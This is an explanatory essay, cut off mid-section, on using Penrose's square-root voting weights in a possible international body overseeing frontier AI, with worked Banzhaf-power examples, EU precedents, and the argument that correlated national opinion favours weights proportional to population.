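# Square-root voting weights for states in an international AI body, and what correlated national opinion does to equal citizen influence

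## How states' votes become citizens' influence

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946 as a method for sharing out votes among states in an international council. It gives each state power in proportion to the square root of its population, so a country with four times as many people as its neighbour gets twice the power. The aim is to give every citizen of every country the same chance of deciding the outcome. Penrose assumed that citizens decide independently of one another, but citizens of the same country often do not, and voting theorists disagree about what should follow from this.

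In 2026 the question became potentially relevant to the oversight of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). On 21 September the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, together with the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could write standards, enable compliance checks, and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Some press accounts, including Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), which relayed Al Jazeera, described a body that would also enforce standards, but the signed text does not mention enforcement. The statement stayed open for more leaders to endorse, and a day later *Dutch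 government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, followed on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He asked member states to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He made a more modest request to reporters at the close of the summit, calling on states to "begin discussions" on a framework that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so any follow-up will fall to his successor.

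It is far from clear that any of this will produce an institution. Neither the United States nor China signed the September statement at its launch, and AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while those two countries compete. So far the UN has a forum and an expert panel, neither of which is a council in which states vote on binding rules. The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report there (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*).

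If states set up such a council, they will have to settle how much each state's vote counts. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* compares the rules that existing organisations use. Smaller organisations and those that deal with security tend to require unanimity, which makes it easier to persuade states to join but slows decisions. Most UN agencies use majority voting. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have used weighted votes since the end of the Second World War, though developing countries pushed back against weighting in the 1960s and 1970s. The UN Security Council gives its permanent members vetoes.

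The choice matters most to countries that now have little say. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley complained that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Giving every state an equal vote would help those governments, but a person in a very large country could reasonably object to having far less influence than a person in a small one.

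### Weight, quota and power

Penrose's rule belongs to the theory of two-tier voting, in which citizens decide within their state and then each state votes as a block in a council. The usual examples are the Council of the European Union, where national governments sit, and the Electoral College, which chooses the US president. In the simplest model, each delegate casts the state's votes for whatever the majority at home prefers. This is a large simplification, because governments don't hold a referendum before every international vote.

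A state's voting weight is the number of votes it casts in the council. The quota is the share of total weight that a decision needs to pass. A state's weight does not measure its power. Napel's survey *Voting Power* (2017) opens with an example of three council members who hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes under simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so the member with 15% has the same power as the member with 48%.

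States can have equal power even when their weights are very unequal. Suppose states A and B have 49 votes each, C has 2, and the quota is 51. A and B together have 98 votes, and either of them together with C has exactly 51, so any two members can again pass a proposal. C therefore has the same power as A with about one twenty-fifth of its weight.

To say this precisely one needs the idea of being pivotal. A state is pivotal when its vote, if changed, would change the outcome. Whether C is pivotal depends on what A and B do, and there are only four possibilities:

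| A (49 votes) | B (49 votes) | Yes votes without C | Is C pivotal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 98 | no, the proposal passes anyway |
| yes | no | 49 | yes |
| no | yes | 49 | yes |
| no | no | 0 | no, the proposal fails anyway |

C is pivotal in two cases out of four. A is also pivotal in two out of four, the cases where B and C disagree. If every other state votes yes or no with equal chance, independently of the rest, all four cases are equally likely and each member is pivotal with probability 1/2. That probability is a state's Banzhaf power. Penrose devised the measure in 1946, but it was forgotten and is now named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who reinvented it in 1965.

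For a council of n states the general recipe is to list every way in which the other n − 1 states could divide into yes and no, count the divisions in which the state in question turns a losing yes side into a winning one, and divide by the number of divisions:

Banzhaf power of a state = (divisions in which it is pivotal) / 2^(n−1)

With three members there are 4 divisions to check, and with ten there are 512.

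The quota matters as much as the weights. If the quota in the council above rises from 51 to 52 and the weights stay the same, C can no longer help A or B reach it, because 49 + 2 is 51. A and B must then both agree for anything to pass, so C's vote never makes a difference. Its Banzhaf power drops from 1/2 to zero, while A and B stay at 1/2. A treaty could thus remove all of a member's influence by raising the quota one point, without changing the member's number of votes.

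The Security Council shows the gap between weight and power in a real institution. A resolution needs nine yes votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members. Leaving abstentions aside, Napel shows that this is equivalent to weighted voting in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each of the ten others has 1, and the quota is 39. Seven to one understates the difference. Counting the divisions gives a permanent member a Banzhaf power of about 5.2% and an elected member about 0.5%, a ratio of ten to one. (Some real rules have no equivalent list of weights at all. The EU Council's qualified majority is one of them. Its members still have a Banzhaf power, since the count only requires knowing which groups of states can pass a proposal.)

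A state presumably cares about getting its way, and under Banzhaf's assumptions this is almost the same as caring about its chance of being pivotal. Its chance of being on the side of the council's decision is one half plus half its Banzhaf power. Each member of the three-state council with quota 51 therefore gets its way three times in four. A member with no power still gets its way half the time, by luck. As Napel stresses, the formula holds only if all divisions of the council are equally likely, so it fails once some states tend to vote together.

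Real states do vote together, and Banzhaf power is a poor guide to how a particular vote will go, since alliances and bargaining skill may decide it. The measure is for people who are writing the rules and do not know which proposals will come up or who will side with whom. The dispute over square-root weights is partly about whether they should act as if they know nothing or build in what they can observe about actual opinion.

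### From a state's power to a citizen's influence

Citizens reach the council only through their state, so a citizen decides the outcome when two things happen together. She has to be pivotal at home, which means that everyone else in her country splits evenly. And her state has to be pivotal in the council. Citizen influence is the chance of both. When the two events are independent, it is a product:

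citizen influence = (chance that she is pivotal at home) × (chance that her state is pivotal in the council)

In a council of three states with one vote each, where two votes pass a proposal, each state has a Banzhaf power of 1/2. Suppose one state has three citizens, another has nine, and each citizen votes by tossing a fair coin. In the smaller state, a citizen is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. In the larger state, the other eight must split four against four, which happens in 70 of the 256 possible patterns, or 27% of the time. Multiplying by the state's power of 1/2 gives a citizen of the smaller state an influence of 25% and a citizen of the larger one about 14%.

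Equal votes for states thus leave the people of the larger state worse off. To have equal influence, they would need their state to have about 1.8 times the small state's power in the council. Three times the power, in proportion to population, would give them more influence than the small state's citizens. Under coin-tossing, a citizen's chance of being pivotal at home falls as the country grows, but more slowly than its population rises. Penrose worked out the rate of this fall for countries of realistic size, and the square root comes from that result.

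The miniature council also shows why the rule applies to voting power and not directly to weights. No set of weights for three states can produce a power ratio of 1.8, because any two states that both have some power in a council of three either have equal power or differ by a factor of three, whatever the quota. Larger councils allow finer gradations, though an exact match may still not exist, and *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) describes finding the best approximation as a complicated optimisation problem. Penrose suggested making the weights themselves proportional to the square root of population and accepting the error.

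These figures rest on two assumptions. The first is that the nine citizens vote independently, like coin tosses. If they tend to agree, because they read the same newspapers or face the same threat, a four-four split becomes rarer and the 27% shrinks. How much it shrinks in a country of millions determines how much extra power a large state should have, and much of the argument over weights is about this number. The second assumption is that an even split at home is unrelated to how other countries vote. If opinion rises and falls worldwide, a proposal that divides one country evenly probably divides others too, so a close vote at home makes a close vote in the council more likely. Multiplying the two average chances then gives too low a figure, and we must calculate the chance of both events happening together.

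A council's voting system does not automatically give citizens equal influence. In *Voting in the European Union*, Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) found that citizens of different countries had unequal influence under both the EU's Treaty of Nice voting system and the scheme proposed to replace it.

### An imaginary council of ten

A fixed example helps in comparing the competing rules. Suppose that ten states form a council to oversee frontier AI. Their populations, rounded, are these:

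| Member | Population (millions) | Share of the ten states' citizens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1,450 | 36.3% |
| China | 1,410 | 35.3% |
| United States | 340 | 8.5% |
| Indonesia | 283 | 7.1% |
| Brazil | 212 | 5.3% |
| Japan | 124 | 3.1% |
| Germany | 84 | 2.1% |
| United Kingdom | 69 | 1.7% |
| Netherlands | 18 | 0.5% |
| Singapore | 6 | 0.2% |

The population figures are slightly out of date. Worldometer's *most populous countries* lists India at 1,477 million and the United States at 349 million in 2026. For the six largest members, the rounded numbers are within 3% of the current ones, and differences of that size don't affect any comparison between voting rules. The ten-country membership is hypothetical and contains a little under half of the world's people. Only Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore were among the countries that launched the September statement.

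India has about 240 times as many people as Singapore. India and China together have almost 72% of the citizens, and the four smallest members have less than 5%. Under one state, one vote, with six votes needed to pass, each member would be pivotal when exactly five of the other nine vote yes. That happens in 126 of the 512 possible divisions, so each has a Banzhaf power of about 25%. Singapore's government would have the same power as India's. A Singaporean would still have more influence than an Indian, entirely because a voter is far less likely to be pivotal at home in a country of 1,450 million.

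Searches up to early December 2026 found no published proposal for an AI body that uses square-root weights. The closest was Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which allocates votes by financial stake and gives the United States 52%, enough to carry most decisions alone. Any discussion of square-root voting for AI therefore applies a known rule to a body that does not yet exist.

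Organizations that use the rule include the International Genetics Federation, the International Mycological Association and the World Federalist Movement, according to *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, but these are scientific and civic associations, not councils of governments. Governments have long known of the rule. Penrose wrote while diplomats were still designing the successor to the League of Nations, and *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) records that EU leaders invoked his suggestion where it suited their interests when they bargained over the voting rules of their Council.

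There are four competing views on how to weight votes in a council like the one above. Supporters of square-root weights argue that the rule gives every citizen equal influence if citizens decide independently and are as likely to say yes as no, which they consider the only assumption that favours nobody. Supporters of weights in proportion to population reply that people in one country tend to vote alike, so a large country's national vote is hardly ever close and its citizens need correspondingly more power in the council to make up for it. Others would give every state a fixed share of the votes plus a share that grows with its population, a rule some models support when opinion is shared across borders as well as within them. Still others reject the aim of equalising citizens' influence through state votes, because governments may not vote as their citizens would and the states that build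 frontier AI may never join a council on such terms.

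## The case for square-root weights

Penrose studied mathematics at Cambridge before he turned to medicine, psychiatry and genetics. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces his interest in voting to the hope, common in 1946, that the new United Nations would grow into a world government. If a world assembly makes decisions that bind everyone, it matters whether a Dutch citizen and an Indian citizen have the same say in it. Penrose concluded that they would if a nation's power in the assembly were proportional to the square root of its electorate. His papers, catalogued in Wellcome Collection's *Statistics of Elections*, include a piece called "Equitable voting in the United Nations".

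Hope of a world government faded as the Cold War set in, and voting theorists largely ignored Penrose's work until the late 1990s. Like Penrose, its later supporters accept that states will vote as blocks and ask only that citizens have equal influence. Square-root weights follow from that requirement by a single calculation.

### The chance of a tie at home

Take a country with an odd number of voters, N, and single out one of them. Her vote decides the national result only if the other N − 1 voters split evenly. Call the size of each half j, so that N − 1 = 2j. If every voter tosses a fair coin, there are 2^(2j) equally likely ways for the others to vote, and (2j)!/(j!)² of them are even splits. So

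chance of a tie = (2j)! / ((j!)² × 2^(2j))

With nine voters j is 4 and the chance is 70/256, the 27% of the earlier example. For a country of millions nobody can usefully work with the factorials themselves, so Penrose used Stirling's formula, which approximates n! by √(2πn) × (n/e)^n. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, set out the steps. The numerator (2j)! becomes √(4πj) × (2j/e)^(2j), and (j!)² becomes 2πj × (j/e)^(2j). When one divides the first by the second, the powers of j/e cancel and leave a factor of 2^(2j), which cancels against the 2^(2j) in the denominator. What remains is √(4πj)/(2πj), or 1/√(πj). Since j is almost exactly N/2,

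chance of being pivotal at home ≈ √(2/(πN))

The approximation is good even for tiny electorates. For nine voters it gives 26.6% where the exact figure is 27.3%, and the error shrinks as N grows. An even number of voters leads to the same formula.

If we treat every inhabitant as a voter, an Indian's chance of being pivotal in a national vote is √(2/(π × 1,450,000,000)), or about 2.1 in 100,000, and a Singaporean's is about 3.3 in 10,000. The Singaporean's chance is only 15.5 times as large, the square root of the ratio between the two populations.

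Życzkowski and Słomczyński explain the square root by comparing the vote count to a random walk. The walker starts at zero and steps right for each yes and left for each no. After N steps the walker is typically about √N steps from the start, because most of the steps cancel. That is about 38,000 steps for India and 2,400 for Singapore. The walker could end up anywhere within a range of roughly that width, so the chance of finishing exactly at zero falls in proportion to 1/√N.

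A citizen's chance of deciding the national vote falls as 1/√N, where N is the state's population, so citizens of all states have equal influence only if a state's power in the council rises as √N. India would need 15.5 times Singapore's power. The argument doesn't rely on protecting small states, and its supporters resent the suggestion that the square root is just a convenient midpoint between equal votes and votes in proportion to population. If citizens vote like independent coin tosses, the square-root rule is the only one that treats them equally.

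The weak point of the argument is its assumption that citizens vote as if by coin toss, and the case for population weights starts there. Penrose knew that this assumption did not match the usual view of the facts. He replied in 1952 that nobody can easily predict what an elected representative will do, so voting is more random than it looks to the voter. Later supporters add that a constitution should ignore present opinions. Grimmett, a probabilist who has worked through the mathematics, is not satisfied, and insists that conclusions be tested against small changes in their assumptions.

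### From power to weights

A treaty has to list voting weights, and Penrose was willing to make them proportional to √N and accept some error in the resulting voting power. The size of the error depends on which other states are in the council.

If a large state has four times the population of each of its three neighbours, it should have twice the power of each under the square-root rule. Suppose it therefore has two votes, each neighbour has one, and a simple majority decides, so a proposal needs three of the five votes. The large state is pivotal whenever one or two of the small states vote yes, which happens in six of the eight ways they can divide. A small state is pivotal when the others cast exactly two yes votes. This happens in two of eight divisions, when only the large state votes yes or only the other two small states do. The large state therefore has three times a small state's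 power instead of twice, and its citizens have 50% more influence than their neighbours.

Adding small states improves matters:

| Small states | Votes needed | Large state pivotal | Small state pivotal | Ratio of power (target 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 of 7 | 20 of 32 | 8 of 32 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 5 of 9 | 70 of 128 | 30 of 128 | 2.33 |

With 2k + 1 small states, the ratio is 2 + 1/k, so it doesn't fall to 2.1 until there are 21 small states.

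This is an instance of Penrose's limit theorem. As Lindner and Machover (2004) state it in *LS Penrose's limit theorem*, if the number of voters grows without limit while the quota stays at half the total weight, then under certain conditions the ratio between any two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights. Penrose sketched a proof in 1952, but his conditions were not sufficient, and Lindner and Machover proved only special cases. They conjectured that exceptions are very rare. Chang, Chua and Machover (2005) tested the conjecture with simulated councils in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*. For Banzhaf power, it held up at a quota of 50% but not at other quotas.

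Even in a council with many members, power can be far out of proportion to voting weight. Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, gives the example of Conder Group, a company with many small shareholders. Its largest shareholder had 35% of the votes and 92% of the power, while the second-largest had 12.5% of the votes and about 0.3% of the power. Leech argues that the relevant measure of size is the effective number of voters, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten equal members have an effective number of ten, and the number drops if one member is much bigger than the rest. As the effective number grows, a state's power approaches proportionality to its weight, provided that the state does not itself have a very large share.

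The toy councils above have effective numbers of 3.6, 5.4 and 7.4. Square-root weights for the EU's 27 members in the 2000s gave about 19. The hypothetical ten-member AI council has about 6.5, because India and China are much larger than the other members. One would therefore expect trouble in such a council.

### A quota that repairs the mismatch

In 2004 Wojciech Słomczyński, a mathematician, and Karol Życzkowski, a physicist, both at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, found that the right quota can bring each country's share of voting power close to its share of the weight. They gave each of the EU's 25 members a weight proportional to the square root of its population and calculated Banzhaf power at a range of quotas. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* reports that at a quota of 62%, the two shares were almost equal for every country, from Luxembourg to Germany. The press called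 the scheme the Jagiellonian Compromise.

The two later derived a formula for the quota:

q = ½ × (1 + √ΣN / Σ√N)

Here ΣN is the total population of all members and Σ√N is the sum of the square roots of their populations. For the EU of 27, the formula gives about 61.6%.

The toy council shows how the repair works. With three small states, the formula gives 76.5% of the five votes, or 3.8, so a proposal needs four. The large state is now pivotal when two or three small states vote yes, which happens in four of eight divisions. A small state is pivotal when the large state and exactly one other small state vote yes, which happens in two of eight, so the ratio is exactly 2. With five small states, the formula sets the threshold at five votes out of seven, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.14.

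A higher quota helps by removing an extra advantage that large states have under a simple majority. A state is pivotal when the others' yes votes fall short of the quota by no more than its own weight, so its power is the chance that their total lands in a range as wide as that weight. When many states vote independently, the total roughly follows a bell curve, and under a simple majority the range lies at the curve's peak. A large state has a wider range, as its weight is meant to provide. But the total it faces also varies less, because it leaves out the state's own votes, which are the biggest single source of variation. The bell curve for that total therefore has a taller peak, which gives the large state more than its share of power. One standard deviation above the middle, this extra advantage almost disappears, because a slightly narrower bell curve has almost the same height there.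 The formula sets the quota at that point.

This rule makes proposals harder to pass. If states vote at random, a large council passes about 15.9% of proposals, the area of the bell curve beyond one standard deviation, compared with half under a simple majority. Życzkowski and Słomczyński, who note this figure, regard a moderately conservative rule as a good thing. A body meant to agree on safety standards for a fast-moving technology might disagree, and would have to decide whether doing nothing is the cautious default.

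### The rule in the ten-member council

The formula gives a quota of 69.7% for the ten-member AI council. The table shows each member's square-root weight, and its share of total Banzhaf power under a simple majority and under that quota. The power figures come from counting, for each member, all 512 ways the other nine can split between yes and no.

| Member | Weight | Power, simple majority | Power, quota 69.7% |
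| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 23.7% | 23.9% | 25.2% |
| China | 23.4% | 23.5% | 24.5% |
| United States | 11.5% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| Indonesia | 10.5% | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| Brazil | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Japan | 6.9% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Germany | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Netherlands | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Singapore | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

India and China together hold 47% of the weight, against 72% of the population. They cannot pass anything alone, though under a simple majority the United Kingdom or any larger member could join them and pass it. (The Netherlands and Singapore are too small: either of them would leave the three just short of half, at 49.7% or 48.6%.)

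Under a simple majority, states' voting power already matches their weights very closely. The formula's quota of 69.7% makes the match slightly worse, because the formula is an approximation for councils with many members of moderate size, which this council lacks. A quota of about 72.5% would bring power back close to weight, but there seems to be little reason to adopt it, since a simple majority already achieves this and passes half of all random proposals, compared with 17% under the 69.7% quota.

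With square-root weights and a simple majority, a citizen's influence is about 1 in 100,000 in each of the ten countries. The Dutch have the least, at 0.9 in 100,000. Under one state, one vote, a Singaporean would have 8 in 100,000 and an Indian about 0.5. If citizens vote as if by independent coin tosses, the square-root rule therefore gives them nearly equal influence, even in a council with an awkward membership.

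The result depends on India and China both being members. When they disagree, they nearly cancel each other out and the other eight decide. Without China, India's power under a simple majority would be 3.2 times that of the United States, instead of the 2.1 times required by the square-root rule. The formula's quota for the remaining nine members, 70.6%, would overcorrect. The other eight would hold 69.1% of the weight, so India would have a veto, but its power would fall to 1.7 times that of the United States because enough of the others would rarely vote with it to reach the quota. If only one of the two joined, which is quite possible, drafters would have to find the weights by trial, calculating power for different lists of weights until it came close to the square roots.

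### Fewer decisions against the majority

Supporters have a further argument that does not depend on anyone casting a decisive vote. A council can adopt a measure that most citizens oppose, because each delegate casts the state's full weight however narrow the majority at home. A decision's majority deficit is the number by which citizens on the losing side outnumber those on the winning side, or zero if the majority wins. The second square-root rule holds that the average deficit is smallest when weights are proportional to √N and the quota is one half. Felsenthal and Machover set out the rule in their 1998 book on voting power, and Życzkowski and Słomczyński credit it to the political theorist Peter Morriss.

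If k of a state's N citizens agree with their delegate, the N − k who disagree cancel out an equal number of those who agree, so the delegate in effect speaks for the margin, 2k − N. A state's weight should reflect the typical size of that margin. If each citizen's opinion were a coin toss, the margin's average size would be √(2N/π), or about 30,400 people in India and 1,950 in Singapore. The ratio is again 15.5.

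Życzkowski and Słomczyński illustrate the point with a union of seven states that has 100 million citizens:

| State | Population (millions) | In favour (millions) | Delegate's vote | Weight by population | Square-root weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three small states, each | 1 | 0.67 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Three medium states, each | 16 | 4 | no | 16 | 4 |
| One large state | 49 | 25 | yes | 49 | 7 |

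Only 39 million citizens support the measure, but it passes by 52 to 48 with weights in proportion to population. The large state's delegate casts all 49 of its votes in favour, although 24 million of the state's people oppose the measure. Four of the seven states also back it, so requiring a majority of both states and people would not stop it. With square-root weights it gets 10 votes out of 22 and fails. But if 45 million of the large state's 49 million people had been in favour, 59 million citizens would have supported the measure and the square-root council would still have rejected it. The theorem doesn't rule out such cases, because it is about averages over votes decided by coin tosses.

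The second rule applies to weights directly, which avoids the difficulty of turning power into weights. But it calls for a quota of one half, and the Jagiellonian Compromise calls for more. Machover (2007) discusses this conflict in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* as an avowed advocate of the rule. A higher quota increases the average majority deficit and makes it harder to pass anything. But governments want to be able to block decisions they dislike, and political stability is a reason to make the status quo hard to change. Machover found the Jagiellonian quota close to ideal but advised against insisting on it. He pointed out that in the EU of 27, square-root weights would be nearly as fair with any quota between 55% and 69%, so politicians could bargain over the quota without damaging the principle.

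A council of ten has less flexibility in choosing its quota. Raising the quota from a simple majority to 69.7% would cut a citizen's influence by 25% in Singapore and by 45% in the United States, so the choice deserves more attention in such a council than Machover gives it for the EU.

### Decisions that are not yes or no

Real negotiations are rarely about a yes or no. Members of a body overseeing frontier AI might have to choose how much computing power a developer may use before it has to report a training run, and they could settle on any amount. A rule derived from coin tosses may not carry over to such choices.

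Maaser and Napel (2006) tested this by simulation in *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*. In their model, each citizen has a preferred position between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the others. A state's delegate takes the position of its median citizen, who has equal numbers of fellow citizens on each side. The council then adopts the position of the pivotal delegate, found by adding up the delegates' weights from the lowest position to the highest until the sum passes half of the total.

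In this setting a citizen's chance of being the median at home is 1/N, rather than proportional to 1/√N. Equal influence therefore requires a state's chance of being pivotal in the council to be proportional to its population. The voting weights themselves need not be proportional to population, because large states get part of the extra power they need from their delegates' positions. The median of a large population varies less than the median of a small one, so the delegates of large states tend to stand near the centre, where delegates are pivotal more often.

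Maaser and Napel gave each state a weight of N^α, where N is its population, and tried values of α from 0 (equal votes) to 1 (votes proportional to population), simulating 10 million decisions for each. In councils of 15 or more states whose sizes were spread evenly over a wide range, the α that came closest to equalizing citizens' influence was 0.5 or within a few hundredths of it. It was also 0.5 for the actual populations of the 25-member EU and of the American states. In the EU case, only Germany was visibly off, with slightly too much influence.

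In four simulated councils of ten with randomly drawn populations, however, the best values of α were 0.5, 0.6, 0.39 and 0. The square root also lost its advantage when the states were nearly equal in size, and when there were mostly small states with one or two large ones. In those cases, it took as many as a hundred members for α to settle at 0.5. The ten-member AI council is small and lopsided, so these simulations provide little evidence for or against using the square-root rule there. They would support the rule for a body that most of the world's states had joined.

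Maaser and Napel have since explained their simulations analytically. In that later paper, they point out that the voting model behind Penrose's rule assumes that compatriots vote no more alike than people from different countries. Their own simulations make the same assumption, and a theorem they proved with Sascha Kurz implies that weights should be proportional to population once compatriots' preferences share a common component. According to the 2006 paper, even a slight dependence between voters may lead to very unequal representation under Penrose's original rule.

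### Proposals to use the rule

The rule has appealed most to people designing institutions from scratch. In 1987 the International Network for a UN Second Assembly (INFUSA) proposed a second chamber for the United Nations with seats allotted by the square root of population. It argued, much as Penrose had, that the method was more than a pragmatic compromise because it gave every voter in the world equal influence. With the populations of 2005, China and India together would have held 9.6% of the weight, against 37% of the world's people. The effective number of members would be about 81, so no state would dominate, and the Jagiellonian formula would put the quota below 56%. In technical terms a world assembly is the easiest place to apply the square-root rule, though so far no government has taken up the idea.

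American courts could have adopted something like square-root weights in the 1960s and 1970s, when Banzhaf's work was part of a debate about unequal districts. The Supreme Court instead rejected weighted voting and required districts of equal size. An international council can't redraw its members' borders, so the question of weights keeps coming back there.

The EU came closest to square-root weights. For decades its Council gave larger members more votes, but fewer than their populations would warrant. Governments bargained over these votes rather than deriving them from Penrose, but the result was similar. In a fitted curve, the votes that the Treaty of Nice gave to 27 members grow roughly as population to the power 0.47. The main exceptions were Germany, Spain and Poland. Germany, with 82.5 million people, had 29 votes, the same as France, and Poland, with 38 million, had 27. The quota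 was so high, at over 70% of the votes, that members' power did not follow their weights closely.

Sweden suggested a more regular scheme before the Nice conference of December 2000, with votes roughly proportional to the square root of population and a quota of 71.57%. The proposal won little support. Machover thinks the Swedes meant it as a tidy version of existing practice rather than an application of Penrose's theory.

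Poland made the case for square-root weights in 2007, when EU leaders were reviving the voting rules of the failed Constitutional Treaty. Under those rules, a decision needs the support of 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the population. Słomczyński and Życzkowski had calculated that this would give Germany 11.9% of the voting power and Poland 5.9%. The Jagiellonian Compromise would give them 9.5% and 6.5%. The double requirement generally favours the largest states, which gain from the population test, and the smallest, which gain from the count of states, at the expense of those in between. At the Brussels summit in June, Poland argued hard for the square root and, by Machover's account, "remained virtually isolated". The leaders kept the double majority, and the EU has used it since 2014.

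This episode is weak evidence for or against the rule, since Poland had an obvious interest in supporting it and Germany in opposing it. Machover reckoned that countries of about 11 million people, such as Greece, Portugal and Belgium, had the most to gain, yet they did not support Poland. He also thought the mathematics put people off, because most people understand voting weight but not voting power, and the formula for the quota makes sense only to those who understand both. This is a serious drawback for a treaty that parliaments have to ratify. A square root is simple to compute, but a minister would still have to explain at home why four times as many people should get only twice as many votes.

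In 2021 the Hungarian think tank Századvég revived the idea of square-root weights. Its *Proposal for reforming voting rules in the Council of the European Union* recommends bringing back country weights and setting them by the square root of population. Századvég expects this to reduce inequalities of influence between citizens and make it easier for the Council to reach decisions. Hungary, with fewer than 10 million people, is one of the medium-sized members that would gain.

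## The case for weights in proportion to population

Penrose's formula assumes that people vote like independent coin tosses. If 1,450 million Indians voted this way, the yes-share would have a standard deviation of 0.0013 percentage points, and nearly every national vote would finish between 49.997% and 50.003%. Singapore's votes would usually finish within about 0.04 points of an even split. Real national votes are almost never that close. Supporters of weights in proportion to population therefore replace the coin-toss assumption, but keep Penrose's aim of equal citizen influence and his way of calculating it.

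### When a whole country moves together

Citizens of one country follow the same news and live under the same government, which may push them all towards yes or no on a given issue. Let p be the chance that a citizen votes yes on an issue. It is the same for everyone in the country and varies from issue to issue around one half. This variation is the national swing, and σ is its standard deviation. With a small σ of one percentage point, p lies between 49% and 51% on about two thirds of issues.

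The yes-share now varies for two reasons. The luck of individual votes adds a variance of 1/(4N), as under Penrose's assumption, and the swing adds σ². If the swing follows a bell curve, so does the yes-share, and the height of its curve at one half is 1/√(2π(1/(4N) + σ²)). Neighbouring values of the yes-share lie 1/N apart, so we multiply the height by 1/N to get the chance of an even split:

chance of being pivotal at home ≈ (1/N) × 1/√(2π(1/(4N) + σ²))

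With σ = 0 this is √(2/(πN)), Penrose's result. When σ² is much larger than 1/(4N), the random variation in individual votes becomes negligible and the chance is approximately 1/(Nσ√(2π)), which is proportional to 1/N instead of 1/√N. The two sources of variation are equal when N = 1/(4σ²), which is 2,500 citizens for a one-point swing and 250,000 for a swing of a tenth of a point. For Singapore to stay near Penrose's formula, its national swing would have to be well below 0.02 points.

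The statisticians I. J. Good and L. S. Mayer derived in 1975 that a citizen's chance of casting the decisive vote is proportional to 1/N, and Chamberlain and Rothschild derived the same result in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (1981). The result doesn't require p, the probability that each citizen votes yes, to follow a bell curve. If p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, every split of the other voters is equally likely. In a country of nine citizens, the other eight would then split four against four one time in nine, compared with 27% of the time if they voted by coin toss.

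A short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord, in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), sets a minimum for the chance that one vote decides an election. Ord assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. If the underdog wins with probability u, the curve has an average height of 2u over the half of the scale where the underdog wins, and at least that over the other half. A curve with one peak must fall or stay level from the midpoint towards at least one end of the scale, so its height at the midpoint is at least 2u, and a single vote among N decides with a probability of at least about 2u/N. Unless the result is nearly certain in advance, the chance can't be much lower than 1/N.

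With a one-point swing in each country, an Indian's chance of being pivotal at home drops from 2.1 in 100,000 to 2.8 in 100 million, and a Singaporean's from 3.3 in 10,000 to 6.6 in a million. The Singaporean's chance is now 242 times the Indian's, the same as the ratio of the two countries' populations. Square-root weights give India only about 15.5 times Singapore's power, so an Indian citizen has about one fifteenth of a Singaporean's influence. Larger swings would lower everyone's chance but not change this ratio, because σ cancels out as long as it is the same in every country.

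In the toy council with one large state and several neighbours a quarter of its size, square-root weights gave the large state's citizens more than their fair share of influence under coin tosses. With national swings, the large state needs four times a small state's power to give its citizens equal influence, and it has less. Its citizens have 0.75, 0.63 or 0.58 of a small-state citizen's influence when there are three, five or seven neighbours. Adding more small states corrected the imbalance under coin tosses, but with national swings it makes the imbalance worse, and the figure falls towards one half.

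The argument from majority deficits ties a state's weight to the typical margin at home. With a one-point swing, that margin is roughly 23 million people in India and 96,000 in Singapore, again in the ratio of their populations. So if states swing independently of one another, this argument also supports proportional weights rather than square-root weights, because proportional weights least often let a minority of citizens win.

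### How close elections are in large places

Everything so far depends on whether σ stays about the same as countries grow. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this with election results. They used the presidential vote in each US state (1960–2000) and elections to both houses of state legislatures (1984–90), the US House of Representatives (1896–1992), the US Senate (1988–96) and European national parliaments (1950–98). Outside the presidential data, they left out any contest in which the loser got less than 10% of the vote.

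For each election they recorded the winner's margin as a share of the vote, so that 600,000 votes against 400,000 counts as 0.2, and plotted it against the number of voters, n. They fitted three curves to each data set. One was a smoothed line with no fixed shape, one was proportional to 1/√n, as the coin-toss model requires, and one was proportional to n^β, with β left free. A β of −0.5 would support the square-root rule, and a β of 0 would mean that large elections are no closer than small ones.

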